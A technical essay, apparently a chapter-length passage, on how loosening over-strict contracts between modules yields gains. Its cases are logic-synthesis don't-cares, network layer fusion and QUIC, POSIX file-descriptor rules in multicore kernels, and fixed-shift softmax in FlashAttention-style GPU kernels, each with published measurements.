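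Engineers want large boxes because they expect some designs to be ruled out later. Erschen, Duddeck and colleagues (2018), in *On the Optimal Decomposition of High-Dimensional Solution Spaces of Complex Systems*, prefer a set of good designs to one optimal design because the optimum may later prove infeasible. A larger box is more likely to still contain a workable design, but it may not contain the best one. Volume is therefore a reasonable target while engineers don't know which designs will remain feasible, but it is a poor measure of final performance.

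Harbrecht, Tröndle and Zimmermann note in *A Sampling-Based Optimization Algorithm for Solution Spaces with Pair-Wise Coupled Design Variables* that boxes separate the teams' work best but are often too small to be practical, as the budget calculation would suggest. Their algorithm instead finds substantially larger two-dimensional regions for pairs of parameters. *Approximating solution spaces as a product of polygons* extends this approach to regions of any polygonal shape.

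That paper also describes a method that divides parameters into those decided early and those decided late. The early ones get wider ranges because the late ones can compensate for them, much as the second module above had to fit within the time the first one left. Vogt (2019) applied the idea to vehicle dynamics in *Solution Compensation Spaces and Optimal Constraints Relaxation in Systems Design*.

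If engineers can find a good design for the modules together before they set the ranges, they lose less by separating the work afterwards. *A systems design approach for the co-design of a humanoid robot arm* (2022) describes a project that first optimised the arm's mechanics and control together. The engineers took their requirements from that result and then computed a box within which the mechanics could vary without regard to the controller's settings.

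Toyota is the best-known user of set-based design, in which teams exchange ranges rather than single values and narrow them as they learn more. *Functional requirements decomposition in set-based design* (2022) distinguishes the range that a sub-function is required to deliver from the range that it can deliver. Engineers first explore what each sub-function can do, then combine the results and narrow them. The paper's test for an initial feasible range has this form:

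```
for every x and u in their ranges,
there is some c in its range
such that f(x, u, c) is in the required output range
```

Because c can depend on x and u, engineers can use it to compensate for them. A box would be stricter, since every value of c would have to work with every x and u. Narrowing ranges over time means the contract keeps changing. A part that met last month's range may fall outside this month's, so someone has to check it again.

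### Don't-cares in circuits

Chip designers have better measurements of what this kind of freedom is worth. Their software shrinks a circuit by rewriting small blocks of logic, and it looks for "don't-cares", cases where a block's output doesn't matter. *Simulation-Guided Boolean Resubstitution* (Lee, Riener and colleagues, 2020) describes two sources of don't-cares inside a circuit.

Some combinations of signals never occur. If an AND gate and an OR gate share the same two inputs, the AND can't output 1 while the OR outputs 0. The next block may do anything with that combination, just as B may do anything with an odd number when A returns only 2x. In other cases the combination does occur, but the block's output doesn't affect the circuit's final outputs, just as the last binary digit doesn't affect the result in the halving example.

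Don't-cares are common. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) examined small pieces of benchmark circuits and found that an average of 4.4 of the 16 input combinations never occurred in pieces with four inputs, and 27.1 of 64 never occurred in pieces with six.

The lack of a single loosest pair of contracts causes trouble here too. Mishchenko and Brayton (2007), in *SAT-Based Complete Don't-Care Computation for Network Optimization*, warn that a circuit may give wrong outputs if software computes the full set of don't-cares for several blocks and then uses them independently. Older tools therefore used a smaller, "compatible" set that is safe for all blocks at once. Mishchenko and Brayton instead compute the full set for one block and rewrite that block before computing the set for the next, so each block's freedom depends on what the software has already done to its neighbours.

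The full sets were typically about 20 percent larger than the compatible sets but simplified circuits only slightly more. On a group of benchmark circuits, the full sets reduced the number of literals (appearances of variables in the circuit's formulas, a rough measure of its size) by 14 percent, compared with 12 percent for the compatible sets.

Don't-cares for single blocks can't describe a choice that several blocks must make together. *A Recursive Paradigm to Solve Boolean Relations*, by Baneres, Cortadella and Kishinevsky, gives the example of two signals that may be 00 or 11 but not 01 or 10. The weather program has the same problem with figures and headings. The paper also describes two signals that feed an AND gate whose output must be 0, so 00, 01 and 10 are all acceptable. Independent contracts can allow at most two of these three, for instance by fixing the first signal at 0.

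A Boolean relation can express both cases because it lists the acceptable combinations of outputs for each input, but it makes the search for a solution much harder. Baneres and colleagues' algorithm first treats the outputs as independent and looks for a solution. If the solution contains a forbidden combination, the algorithm splits the relation into two smaller ones and tries again.

*Robust Window-based Multi-node Technology-Independent Logic Minimization* gives an example of a small circuit that can be simplified only by changing two gates together. An AND gate and an OR gate both receive x and y, and an XOR gate, which returns 1 when its inputs differ, combines their outputs. Changing either of the first two gates alone would change the final output, so neither has any don't-cares. But the designer can delete both and feed x and y straight into the XOR gate without changing the final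 output. For example, when x is 1 and y is 0, the XOR gate's inputs change from 01 to 10, and it returns 1 for both.

The same paper used 15 larger circuits to test a program that rewrites blocks in pairs. A tool based on single-block don't-cares had reduced the literals by 2 percent on average, and the pair method's circuits had 15 percent fewer literals than the ones that tool produced. On one circuit where the single-block tool had saved nothing, the pair method cut the count from 992 to 598. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rewriting blocks together, because the pair method also used a different program to find the new logic. Still, letting the single-block tool examine a much larger part of the circuit around each block improved its results by less than 0.5 percent.

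A tool can make all these savings by ignoring requirements on intermediate values, without changing the circuit's overall function or contract.

In *External Don't Cares in Logic Synthesis* (2023), Lee, Riener and De Micheli tested the effect of loosening that outer contract. They took ten circuits with 12 inputs and three outputs that their strongest optimiser could not reduce any further. They then specified that 248 of the 4,096 input combinations would never occur, and that one output wouldn't matter whenever another was 0. With this added information, the optimiser removed between 0.5 and 31 percent of the gates, averaging about 10 percent.

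On four of the ten circuits, the optimiser saved more with one of these freedoms than with both. Any solution that is acceptable with one freedom is also acceptable with both, so the optimiser must have failed to find the better solution when it had both.

This is close to comparing a fused-only version with a fused-and-loosened one, because the tool and circuits stayed the same and only the contract changed. But Lee and colleagues had to generate the freedoms at random because the benchmarks don't include any, so the 10 percent is not an estimate of how much looser contracts would improve real chips. At the time, no open-source synthesis tool could use such freedoms, so designers who relied on those tools would have gained nothing from a looser contract.

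## Contracts that fix an order nobody needs

Lee and colleagues had to invent the freedoms they gave their circuits, but software engineers can study real examples, because many published contracts fix an order that few users need. TCP must deliver bytes to the receiving program in the order the sender wrote them. Unix must give a newly opened file the lowest free number, so the numbers depend on the order in which a program opens its files. Engineers have since loosened both contracts and have also measured how much they could gain without changing them.

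### Fusing the layers of a network stack

A computer that receives data from a network has to do several things to every byte, such as copy it, add it to a checksum and convert it to the machine's own format. In 1990 David Clark, who wrote RFC 817, and David Tennenhouse proposed two ways to reduce the time this takes in *Architectural Considerations for a New Generation of Protocols*. Integrated Layer Processing fuses the loops of several layers into one. Application Level Framing changes the contract by having the sending application divide its data into units that the receiver may process in any order.

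On the test machine, copying ran at 130 megabits per second and checksumming at 115. Doing one after the other takes 1/130 + 1/115 seconds per megabit, or just over 60 megabits per second. A single loop that did both ran at 90, which is 48 percent faster. Converting integers to a standard exchange format ran at only 28, and adding the checksum to that loop lowered the speed to 24. Separate loops would have run at about 22.5, so fusing them gained only 7 percent.

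A count of memory accesses explains most of the difference. Abbott (1993), in *A Language-Based Approach to Protocol Implementation*, gives a formula for it. Suppose n steps each read every word of a message, and w of them also write it back. Separate loops access memory n + w times per word, while a fused loop needs only one read and one write. If memory access takes nearly all the time, the gain from fusion approaches

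```
(n + w) / 2 − 1
```

Copying and checksumming are two steps, one of which writes, so fusing them can gain at most 50 percent. The measured gain was 48 percent. The gain is far below the limit when the arithmetic is slow, as it was for format conversion. In an extreme case that Abbott cites, the fused loop included DES encryption, and throughput rose by 0.5 percent.

The largest early gains came from loops tested apart from the rest of the network software. In *High Performance Protocol Architecture*, Dabbous and Diot mention a fivefold reduction in processing time when researchers fused six simple steps in loops written by hand in assembly language. Clark and Tennenhouse also tested their loops in isolation, and Abbott objects that their tests unrealistically assumed that no data stayed in the processor's cache between steps.

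Complete systems gained less. *Increasing network throughput by integrating protocol layers* (Abbott and Peterson, 1993) presented a technique that automatically fuses separately written protocols, so the source code stays modular. Abbott's dissertation has measurements for three combinations of a checksum, a byte-order reversal and a simple form of encryption. The fused versions ran 20 to 87 percent faster as isolated loops on three workstations. Complete send operations, timed on one of the workstations, gained 17, 29 and 36 percent. However, the encryption was an artificial version that read and wrote data in the same pattern as DES but left out the slow arithmetic.

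Braun and Diot (1995), in *Protocol Implementation Using Integrated Layer Processing*, tested a file transfer program with real calculations in the loop, fusing data encoding, encryption and the TCP checksum. Their later paper, *Performance evaluation and cache analysis of an ILP protocol implementation* (1996), reports a throughput gain of 10 to 20 percent, compared with 50 percent for simple loops. Fusion removed up to 30 percent of memory accesses but did not lower the proportion that missed the cache. Braun and Diot recommended fusion only for loops made of several very simple steps.

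### Keeping the order that matters

Fusing protocols changes the order of their work, and some of the original order is necessary. Suppose one layer rejects packets with a bad checksum, and the layer above records which packets have arrived. When the layers run one after the other, a corrupted packet never reaches the upper layer. In a fused loop, both layers handle the data before the checksum is complete. If the upper layer has already recorded a corrupted packet as received, it may treat the good copy that arrives later as a duplicate and discard it.

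Abbott's tool avoids this by splitting each layer's work into stages. On the receiving side, the layers first read their headers in turn, then process the data together in one loop, and finally accept or reject the packet in turn. A layer may change its permanent records only in the final stage, after the layers below it have accepted the packet. The contracts did not require each layer to finish before the next began, so the tool could relax that order without changing them.

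The tool can fuse protocols only if each one allows the application's data to be processed separately from the headers, and if that data fills a whole number of machine words. An existing protocol that breaks either condition needs a new specification before the tool can use it. Loosening a contract therefore doesn't always help the tool, because fusion depends on these extra requirements.

Some layers also block fusion. A layer that reassembles long messages from fragments may receive the fragments out of order or mixed with those of other messages, and the layers above usually can't process a fragment without all the earlier ones. Application Level Framing moves splitting and reassembly to the bottom of the stack, where they no longer interrupt the fused loop.

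### What a lost packet does to the loop

TCP's ordering rule causes a similar interruption whenever a packet is lost. Suppose the network loses packet 5 of a file but delivers packets 6 to 20. TCP cannot give those packets to the application until a new copy of packet 5 arrives, which usually takes at least one round trip. The receiver can check packets 6 to 20 immediately, but it has to store them and read them again later to convert them, which brings back the extra pass over memory that fusion had removed.

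The delay can do more harm than the extra pass. Suppose the application converts data at 24 megabits per second, the network delivers 20, and the missing packet takes 40 milliseconds to arrive. By then 0.8 megabits have piled up. The application can reduce the backlog by only 4 megabits per second, so it needs another 200 milliseconds to catch up. If the network also delivered 24 megabits per second, the application would never catch up. Clark and Tennenhouse worried about this because conversion was the slowest step, so an idle converter wasted the system's scarcest resource.

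No fusion tool can remove this delay while keeping TCP's contract. The application must be allowed to start on packet 6 and must know where the result belongs. TCP numbers the bytes, but if the conversion changes the length of the data, a byte's number doesn't give its place in the converted file. Under Application Level Framing, each unit carries enough information for the application to place it. Dabbous and Diot give the example of an image server whose messages correspond to identifiable parts of a picture. The receiver can decompress and paint these parts in whatever order they arrive and still produce the whole picture.

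This saving needs both remedies, as does part of the saving in the four-measurement test. The fused loop stops at every gap unless the ordering is loosened. Looser ordering alone lets the application start on later packets sooner, but it still makes all the separate passes over the data.

Dabbous and Diot report a performance gain from designing protocols on these principles. One of their experiments compares a JPEG player that uses ordinary TCP in the operating system's kernel with one that uses a new protocol built for Application Level Framing. Because the whole transport protocol changed, the comparison can't isolate the benefit of dropping the ordering requirement.

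### From TCP to QUIC

The same rule later delayed web browsers. HTTP/2, a 2015 version of the protocol that browsers use to request pages, sends all the files from a server over one TCP connection. If the network loses a packet from a photograph, TCP holds back a style sheet that arrives after it, even though the browser could use the style sheet immediately.

QUIC, a protocol that Google developed and the IETF published as RFC 9000 in 2021, divides a connection into streams. It delivers the bytes within each stream in order but guarantees no order between streams. HTTP/3, which runs on QUIC, gives each request its own stream, so a program reading a single file still gets the order it is likely to need.

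How much this helps depends on how the server mixes the files. Suppose 100 packets arrive while the receiver waits for a missing one. If they are split evenly among ten files, TCP holds back all 100 and QUIC holds back about 10. But if the server sends each file in full before starting the next, most of the 100 probably belong to the same file as the missing packet, and QUIC has to hold them back too.

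Dropping the order also revealed that one module, header compression, depended on it. HTTP/2 compresses each request's headers by referring to earlier headers, so both ends must process them in the same order. Google's early version of QUIC kept this method and therefore sent all headers through one ordered stream. HTTP/3 uses a new method called QPACK. A sender can refer only to headers that the receiver has confirmed, which compresses less, or it can also refer to newer ones, which may make a stream wait.

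*The QUIC Transport Protocol* (2017), by Langley and colleagues at Google, reports how the early version of QUIC performed on live traffic. It reduced the time to answer a Google search by 8.0 percent on desktop and 3.6 percent on mobile. On YouTube, it reduced the rate at which videos paused to load by 18.0 percent on desktop and 15.3 percent on mobile. The looser ordering accounts for an unknown part of these gains, because QUIC also sets up encrypted connections in fewer round trips and detects lost packets more accurately.

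QUIC at first used about 3.5 times as much server processor time as TCP with encryption, and engineering work reduced this to about twice as much. By the measure that Clark and Tennenhouse used for their loops, QUIC was worse than TCP, even though users waited less.

### When no caller can tell the order

In operating systems, an unnecessary order mainly prevents processor cores from working independently. Each core keeps copies of recently used memory in its own cache, in small blocks called cache lines. Cores can read the same line, or write to different lines, without communicating. But if one core writes to a line that others are using, the cores have to pass it back and forth.

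In *The Scalable Commutativity Rule*, Clements, Kaashoek and colleagues (2015) measured this overhead on an 80-core machine. Opening a file typically took 1,000 to 2,000 processor cycles, but a single write to a contested cache line could take more than 50,000. They call operations conflict-free if no core writes to a line that another core reads or writes. Conflict-free operations usually scale, meaning twice as many cores complete about twice as many operations.

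Operations commute if no caller can tell which order they ran in, either from their results or from anything a caller does later. Under their rule, whenever operations commute, some correct implementation is conflict-free while it runs them. Engineers can therefore check whether a contract allows scaling before anyone writes the program.

For example, suppose two programs create files named "a" and "b" in the same directory. These operations commute, because the directory ends up the same in either order. Clements and colleagues at first thought the operations obviously couldn't scale, because both change the directory. But a kernel can store the directory as a table with many separately locked compartments, and the two operations then conflict only if both names fall in the same compartment.

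Whether operations commute can also depend on the circumstances. If two programs both try to create a file called "a" and require that it not already exist, one succeeds and the other fails, which reveals the order. If "a" already exists, both fail in either order, so the operations commute.

The exact definition uses histories, which are sequences of calls and their results. Let S be the set of histories that the contract allows. Let X be what has already happened, Y the operations in question, and Z anything that might follow. Y′ is any reordering of Y that keeps the calls within each thread in order (a thread is a sequence of instructions that can run alongside others in the same program). Then Y commutes after X if, for every Y′ and every Z,

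```
X, Y, Z is in S  exactly when  X, Y′, Z is in S
```

and if the same is true when Y is replaced by the beginning of any of its reorderings. The extra condition rules out cases that commute only because of what happens later. Suppose one thread sets a variable to 1 and then to 2, while another sets it to 2. The variable always ends up as 2. But after one operation from each thread it could be 1 or 2, depending on the order, and a real program can't count on the last operation to hide the difference.

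### Why the rule holds, and where it stops

The proof builds a conflict-free implementation out of any correct one, however slow. The new implementation gives each thread a private script that lists the calls it will make and the right answers. As long as the threads follow their scripts, each one reads its answers from its own script and touches no shared memory.

If a thread departs from its script, the new implementation passes M all the calls made so far and returns M's responses from then on. It has no record of how calls from different threads were interleaved, because keeping one would have required shared memory. But it can use any interleaving that keeps each thread's own calls in order, because no caller can tell the difference.

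Nobody would use this program, since it is fast only for one sequence of calls known in advance. The proof shows only that the contract allows a conflict-free implementation. A practical kernel needs one design that works in many situations, and sometimes no such design exists. Suppose one operation records a number and another returns the largest number so far. If each thread keeps its own maximum, recording never causes conflicts, but finding the overall maximum means reading every thread's memory. If the threads share one maximum, looking it up is conflict-free as long as nobody records a larger number. Clements and colleagues give a history in which either half could be conflict-free, but no single implementation could make both so.

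The converse is false, because some operations that don't commute can be implemented without conflicts. For example, a counter might have one operation that adds 1 and another that may return either the count or "retry". The count returned can depend on which operation runs first, so the two don't commute. But an implementation that ignores every addition and always returns "retry" meets the contract and needs no shared memory.

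Clements and colleagues prove a narrower version, which covers only the histories that a particular implementation can produce. If the operations don't commute within that set, the implementation must have conflicts. An implementation can therefore sometimes avoid conflicts by using less of the freedom its contract allows, provided that it remains useful.

Even this version assumes that cores coordinate only through shared memory, but some machines also have clocks that stay synchronised across cores. On these machines, threads appending to the same file can each write timestamped entries to a private log, and a later reader can sort them. The appends cause no conflicts even though they don't commute. The kernel works out their order only when someone reads the file, and sorting the logs may then be slow.

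### The lowest free number

When a program opens a file, a Unix kernel returns a small number, called a file descriptor, that the program uses to read or write the file. POSIX, the standard for the Unix interface, requires the kernel to return the lowest number that the program isn't already using. Suppose a program is using 0, 1 and 2, and two of its threads open files "a" and "b" at the same time:

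| Which call runs first | Number for "a" | Number for "b" |
|---|---|---|
| Opening "a" | 3 | 4 |
| Opening "b" | 4 | 3 |

The numbers depend on the order of the calls, so the calls don't commute. Choosing a number requires checking which ones other threads have just taken, so the cores have to coordinate even when they are opening unrelated files.

If the contract allowed any unused number, both rows of the table would be acceptable in either order. The calls would commute, and the kernel could give each core its own range of numbers.

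Most programs only need a number that doesn't belong to another open file, but some older ones depend on the stricter rule that a new file gets the lowest unused number. For example, a Unix program could redirect its input by closing file 0 and immediately opening another file, which would then become file 0. Clements and colleagues kept the rule as the default in sv6, their experimental kernel, and added an option called O_ANYFD for programs that accept any unused number.

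POSIX is less strict about inode numbers, which identify files within a file system. A new file may receive any inode number that isn't in use. Typical file systems still reuse the numbers of deleted files when they run out of new ones, and cores must coordinate to find them. In sv6, each core counts upwards and attaches its own core number. POSIX already allowed this, so the interface didn't have to change.

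### How much was only implementation

Clements and colleagues built a tool called COMMUTER to test real kernels. It takes a model of an interface, works out when pairs of operations commute, and generates a test for each kind of case where they do. It then runs the kernel on a simulated machine and records whether the cores touch the same memory in conflicting ways. COMMUTER generated 26,238 tests from a model of 18 POSIX calls for files and memory.

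Version 3.8 of the Linux kernel was conflict-free in 17,206 of the 26,238 cases, or 65 percent. In many of the others, it locked a whole directory to create one file, or updated a shared count of how many threads were using an object. The new kernel, sv6, was conflict-free in 26,115 cases, or 99 percent, with essentially the same interface. Most of the remaining 123 cases involved operations that changed nothing, such as two threads moving to the same position in a file. Every fix that Clements and colleagues considered for these cases would have noticeably slowed more common operations.

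In 8,909 tests, Linux had conflicts that the POSIX contracts did not require. An engineer who saw only that Linux scaled badly could easily have blamed those contracts too much.

However, COMMUTER tests only operations that commute, so it leaves out cases where the contract itself stops operations from commuting, such as two threads opening files and receiving different numbers under the lowest-number rule. The percentages also weight every test equally, regardless of how common the operation is or how much time a conflict wastes. They measure how much of the freedom allowed by the existing contract each kernel used, but give little indication of the value of allowing more.

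Clements and colleagues also achieved part of the improvement by loosening contracts inside the kernel. A kernel counts the users of each object so that it can free unused objects. The usual contract requires the operation that lowers the count to report immediately whether the count has reached zero. In sv6 this operation reports nothing, and a separate check looks for unused objects every 10 milliseconds. The cores can then keep private counts and combine them later. Freeing memory a few milliseconds late generally makes no difference to applications.

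Another internal contract required more information than some callers need. Kernels commonly have a function that looks up a file name and returns the file's inode. Callers that only need to check whether the name exists still have to read the inode, which can conflict with a thread renaming another file to that name. The sv6 kernel has a separate function that checks only the name.

POSIX is a module contract for someone designing a whole mail system but the end-to-end requirement for someone designing the inside of a kernel. An application programmer would therefore see the gain from Linux to sv6 as better implementation, while a kernel programmer would see it as partly the result of renegotiating contracts inside the kernel. As in the sorting example, contract-preserving fusion could in principle have reached the same result, since the reference counts are not visible to applications,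 but someone had to invent the new way of counting.

### Gains from changing the interface

Clements and colleagues also proposed changes to POSIX itself:

| What POSIX or current practice requires | Looser alternative |
|---|---|
| `open` returns the lowest free number | Return any free number |
| `fstat` returns every attribute of a file | Return only the attributes the caller requests |
| `fork` copies the whole process, even if the program is about to replace the copy | Create the new process directly, with the existing call `posix_spawn` |
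| Messages on a local socket arrive in the order sent | Deliver them in any order |
| `munmap` makes memory unavailable to all threads before it returns | Release the memory a little later |

They ran the old and new versions of the first four on sv6, on the same 80-core machine. Using one kernel for both removes most of the differences that complicate the comparison with Linux.

The `fstat` test comes closest to isolating the contract's effect. Half the cores repeatedly called `fstat` on a file while the other half added and removed extra names for it. The attributes `fstat` returns include the number of names, so these operations don't commute. When the calls requested every attribute except that number, both halves scaled perfectly.

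For comparison, Clements and colleagues built a version of the full `fstat` with a single shared counter. Each call had exactly one cache miss, for the line that held the count. They argue that no implementation could do better while other cores were changing the count, yet performance still fell sharply as they added cores. This is a rare case in which engineers know roughly the best that any program can do under a contract.

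Spreading the counter across the cores lets the other half of the test scale, but the full `fstat` then has to add up the pieces. With 80 pieces, it took 3.9 times as long as on Linux. Callers that don't need the number of names avoid this extra work.

In the test of `open`, throughput grew in proportion to the number of cores when programs accepted any free number, but the lowest-number rule limited it severely. On a single core, the two versions were equally fast, and both were 27 percent faster than Linux, partly because sv6 skips work such as checking permissions.

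A simple mail server tested a more realistic mix of operations. With the standard interfaces, its throughput collapsed beyond a small number of cores. A second version accepted any file number, used `posix_spawn`, and let notifications of new messages arrive in any order. Its throughput grew 7.5-fold between 10 and 80 cores, close to the ideal of 8. Mail can already arrive out of order, so users lose little from unordered notifications. But Clements and colleagues changed all three contracts together, so the result doesn't show which mattered most.

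The measured gains fall into these groups:

| Change | Effect | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum joined to copying | 48% faster | Fusion |
| Fused loops in complete protocols | 10–36% faster | Fusion |
| TCP replaced by QUIC | Searches 3.6–8.0% faster | Renegotiation and other protocol changes |
| Linux replaced by sv6 | Conflict-free tests up from 65% to 99% | Better implementation, with looser contracts inside the kernel |
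| Number of names left out of `fstat` | Perfect scaling instead of a sharp decline | Renegotiation |
| Looser interfaces for the mail server | 7.5-fold growth instead of collapse | Renegotiation, with code that uses the new freedom |

The last two effects depend on the size of the machine. Abbott's formula gives a fixed limit for fusing a given set of loops, but an unnecessary order between cores slows programs more as the number of cores grows. On one core, changing the contract for `open` gained nothing, and all of the advantage over Linux came from other differences between the kernels. On 80 cores, the contract was the main obstacle. The share of the gap due to over-specified contracts can therefore change with the hardware, even if the contracts and programs stay the same.

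### Costs that every implementation must pay

Some contracts slow down even a single thread. *Laws of Order* (Attiya et al., 2011) studies pairs of operations that can each affect the other's result. Suppose a shared pool contains one job, and two threads try to take it. The contract requires that exactly one succeeds, so whichever goes first changes the other's result.

Each thread has to record in memory that it is taking the job, then check that the other hasn't done so. But a processor can delay a write while it carries out later reads. Both threads might check before either write becomes visible to the other, and both would then take the job. The program can prevent this with a fence, an instruction that makes the processor finish earlier writes before it continues, or with an atomic instruction, which reads and writes memory in one indivisible step.

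Attiya and colleagues proved that every correct implementation of such operations must sometimes use one of these two methods. As Clements and colleagues point out, both methods interfere with how the processor reorders its own work, so they slow it down even when no other core is using the same memory. Neither fusion nor better programming can remove the need for them entirely while the contract stays the same.

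The proof assumes linearizability, which means that each operation appears to take effect at a single moment between the call and the reply. Paul McKenney, a Linux kernel developer, has noted that the result may not apply to contracts that don't require this. Michael, Vechev and Saraswat had already loosened such a contract in *Idempotent Work Stealing* (2009). Their job pool may hand out the same job more than once, which lets a thread take its own jobs without the slow synchronisation instructions. This is safe for a job such as recomputing part of an image, where a repeat only wastes time. But users need a job that sends a payment to run exactly once, and the slowdown from synchronisation comes with that requirement.

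## Exact intermediate values: the case of attention kernels

TCP and POSIX over-specify the order of events. A contract can also over-specify a number, as in the rounding example. Attention in language models is a well-measured case, because engineers have repeatedly loosened the requirements on one of its intermediate values since 2018.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In attention, the model computes a row of scores for each token, with one score for every token whose information it may use. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses them to average the tokens' values, which are lists of numbers.

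The function that turns scores into weights is called softmax:

```
weight of i = e^x_i / (e^x_1 + ... + e^x_n)
```

With scores of 2 and 5, the exponentials are 7.39 and 148.41. They add up to 155.80, so the weights are 0.047 and 0.953.

Larger scores can cause overflow, because the usual 32-bit format can't hold a number above about 3.4 × 10^38, and e^x passes that limit when x is about 89. The standard softmax module therefore finds the largest score in the row, the row maximum, and subtracts it from every score before exponentiating. The largest exponential is then e^0 = 1, so nothing overflows. Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, noted that all the major deep learning frameworks did this.

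### Any shift gives the same weights

Subtracting a number m from every score multiplies every exponential by e^(−m). The same factor appears above and below the line, so it cancels:

```
e^(x_i − m) / sum of e^(x_k − m)
    = e^(−m) · e^x_i / (e^(−m) · sum of e^x_k)
    = e^x_i / sum of e^x_k
```

Nothing in this calculation requires m to be the row maximum. For the scores 2 and 5:

| Shift | Exponentials | Sum | Weights |
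|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.39 and 148.41 | 155.80 | 0.047 and 0.953 |
| 2 | 1 and 20.09 | 21.09 | 0.047 and 0.953 |
| 5 | 0.05 and 1 | 1.05 | 0.047 and 0.953 |

The row maximum is therefore an intermediate value that no user needs. Suppose A's contract is "return the largest score" and B's is "subtract the number you receive, then compute the weights". In exact arithmetic, the loosest safe contract for A lets it return any number.

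Computer arithmetic limits the choice of shift a little. If the shift is far too low, the exponentials overflow. If it is far too high, they all round to zero and the program divides zero by zero. With 32-bit numbers, a shift within about 70 of the true maximum avoids both failures, even for very long rows.

### Starting before the maximum is known

Using the exact maximum slows the program down because the standard module must read the whole row to find it before it can start adding up the exponentials. The module passes over the row three times, first to find the maximum, then to add up the exponentials, and finally to compute the weights. Each score requires four memory accesses (three reads and one write).

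Milakov and Gimelshein combined the first two passes by keeping a running maximum m and a running sum d. When a larger score appears, the program corrects the old sum:

```
m_new = max(m_old, x)
d_new = d_old · e^(m_old − m_new) + e^(x − m_new)
```

After the score 2, m is 2 and d is 1. When the score 5 arrives, m rises to 5, the old sum shrinks to e^(−3) = 0.05, and the new term adds 1, so d becomes 1.05, as in the last row of the table.

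This "online" softmax needs three memory accesses per score instead of four. On an NVIDIA V100 GPU, it ran up to 1.3 times as fast as the standard version on thousands of rows of at least 4,000 scores each. With only ten rows it was about 1.15 times as fast, and with fewer than 1,000 scores per row it was hardly faster.

Milakov and Gimelshein also fused softmax with a step that picks out the k largest weights. Their figures cover all four versions in the four-measurement test, counted here in memory accesses per score:

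| Version | Accesses |
|---|---|
| Separate steps, exact maximum first | 5 |
| Fused, exact maximum first | 2 |
| Separate steps, running maximum | 4 |
| Fused, running maximum | 1 |

Fusion removes three accesses and the running maximum removes one, whichever comes first, but the speedup credited to each depends on the order. For rows of 25,000 scores and k = 5, the last version was almost five times as fast as the first. Milakov and Gimelshein attribute a factor of 2.5 to fusion and a factor of 2 to the running maximum. If the running maximum were counted first, the same accesses would give it a factor of only 1.25 and fusion a factor of 4. At k = 30, the last version was only 1.4 times as fast as the first, because keeping track of the 30 largest scores took most of the time.

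### FlashAttention and the out-of-date maximum

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends the running maximum to the whole attention step. It is a GPU kernel, a program that runs on a graphics processor. It processes the scores in blocks called tiles, which fit in fast on-chip memory, and never stores the full table of scores. For 32,768 tokens, that table would have more than a billion entries.

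For each row, the kernel keeps the running maximum m, the sum of the exponentials d, and a weighted sum of the values, O. After each tile it updates all three:

```
m_new = max(m_old, largest score in the tile)
c     = e^(m_old − m_new)
d_new = c · d_old + sum of e^(x − m_new) over the tile
O_new = c · O_old + sum of e^(x − m_new) · value over the tile
```

At the end it divides O by d. Suppose the token with score 2 has the value 10, the token with score 5 has the value 20, and they fall in different tiles. After the first tile, m = 2, d = 1 and O = 10. After the second, c = 0.0498, d = 1.0498 and O = 20.498. Dividing gives 19.53, the correct weighted average.

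Whenever the maximum rises, the kernel must multiply all of O by c. This rescaling matters more on newer GPUs. On NVIDIA's B200, each processor can do 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials. For a tile of 256 by 128 scores, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials each take 2,048 cycles, so any further softmax work can easily slow the kernel.

Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, therefore let the maximum go out of date. Their kernel corrects the sums only when the new maximum would make c smaller than 1/256, and otherwise keeps using the old shift. In the example, the maximum rises from 2 to 5, a factor of only about 20. FlashAttention-4 leaves m at 2 and adds e^3 = 20.09 to d and 20 × 20.09 to O. The result is 411.7 / 21.09, which is again 19.53. (In practice 32 threads run together, and they all make the correction if any one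 of them needs it.)

On the B200, FlashAttention-4 ran up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of NVIDIA's cuDNN library and up to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel written in the GPU language Triton. Zadouri and colleagues don't report how much of this speedup came from skipping corrections. Their kernel also overlaps matrix and softmax work in a new way, and computes 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials with polynomials on units that would otherwise be underused. In a blog post also called *FlashAttention-4*, the team writes that newer versions of cuDNN have adopted many of these techniques and now perform about as well.

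### Dropping the running maximum

*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) went further and fixed the shift. In dense attention, where every token can use every other token, its kernel subtracts a constant chosen before the program runs. In causal attention, where each token can use only itself and earlier tokens, the kernel uses the maximum of the first tile it reads for each row and never updates that value.

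The causal version needs a safeguard because a later score may be far above the first tile's maximum. The kernel checks the shift, the sums and the accumulated output for each group of 128 rows. If a group fails, a second, slower program recomputes its 256-row tile using the running maximum, so the fast path can have a loose contract.

Stashuk and colleagues compared their kernels with FlashAttention-4 on a B200, using six sequence lengths. The forward pass computes the output, and the backward pass computes the gradients needed for training:

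| Kernel | Change in speed |
|---|---|
| Dense, forward | 13.0% faster |
| Dense, backward | 10.4% faster |
| Causal, forward | 1.5% slower |
| Causal, backward | 8.0% faster |

The dense figures can't show how much the fixed shift contributes, because the same kernels include other changes that Stashuk and colleagues did not test separately. The kernels also distribute work differently among the processors, store a reciprocal so that the backward pass can skip some steps, and use an approximate exponential with errors of up to 6.9 percent.

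The causal forward kernel isolates the shift's effect better because it uses ordinary exponentials. At the shortest length, 1,024 tokens, it still used a running maximum, so that result doesn't measure the shift's effect. On the other five lengths it was about 1.1 percent slower on average, even though it also skips some work on scores that causal attention never uses, which should have made it faster. Stashuk and colleagues explain that causal rows have fewer tiles, so the matrix units still spend time waiting for the weights even when there are no corrections to make.

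None of these runs triggered the safeguard, though the timings include launching the second program. In a separate check with smaller vectors, it was triggered by one of 24,576 groups at 16,384 tokens and five of 49,152 at 32,768 tokens. All the inputs were random numbers, so real models might trigger it more often.

Wu, Korhonen and Carabano Bravo (2026) report real data from a similar kernel for AMD chips in *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention*. They also freeze the first tile's maximum as the shift, on the grounds that "any value serves". When the exponential of a score is more than 2^32 times that of the shift, the kernel raises the shift and corrects the sums immediately. In 3,200 attention calls from a video-generation model, this happened in 0.063 percent of tiles on average and 0.67 percent in the worst call. Turning the check off for the five worst calls made the output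 NaN ("not a number"), so the check is necessary even though it rarely triggers a correction.

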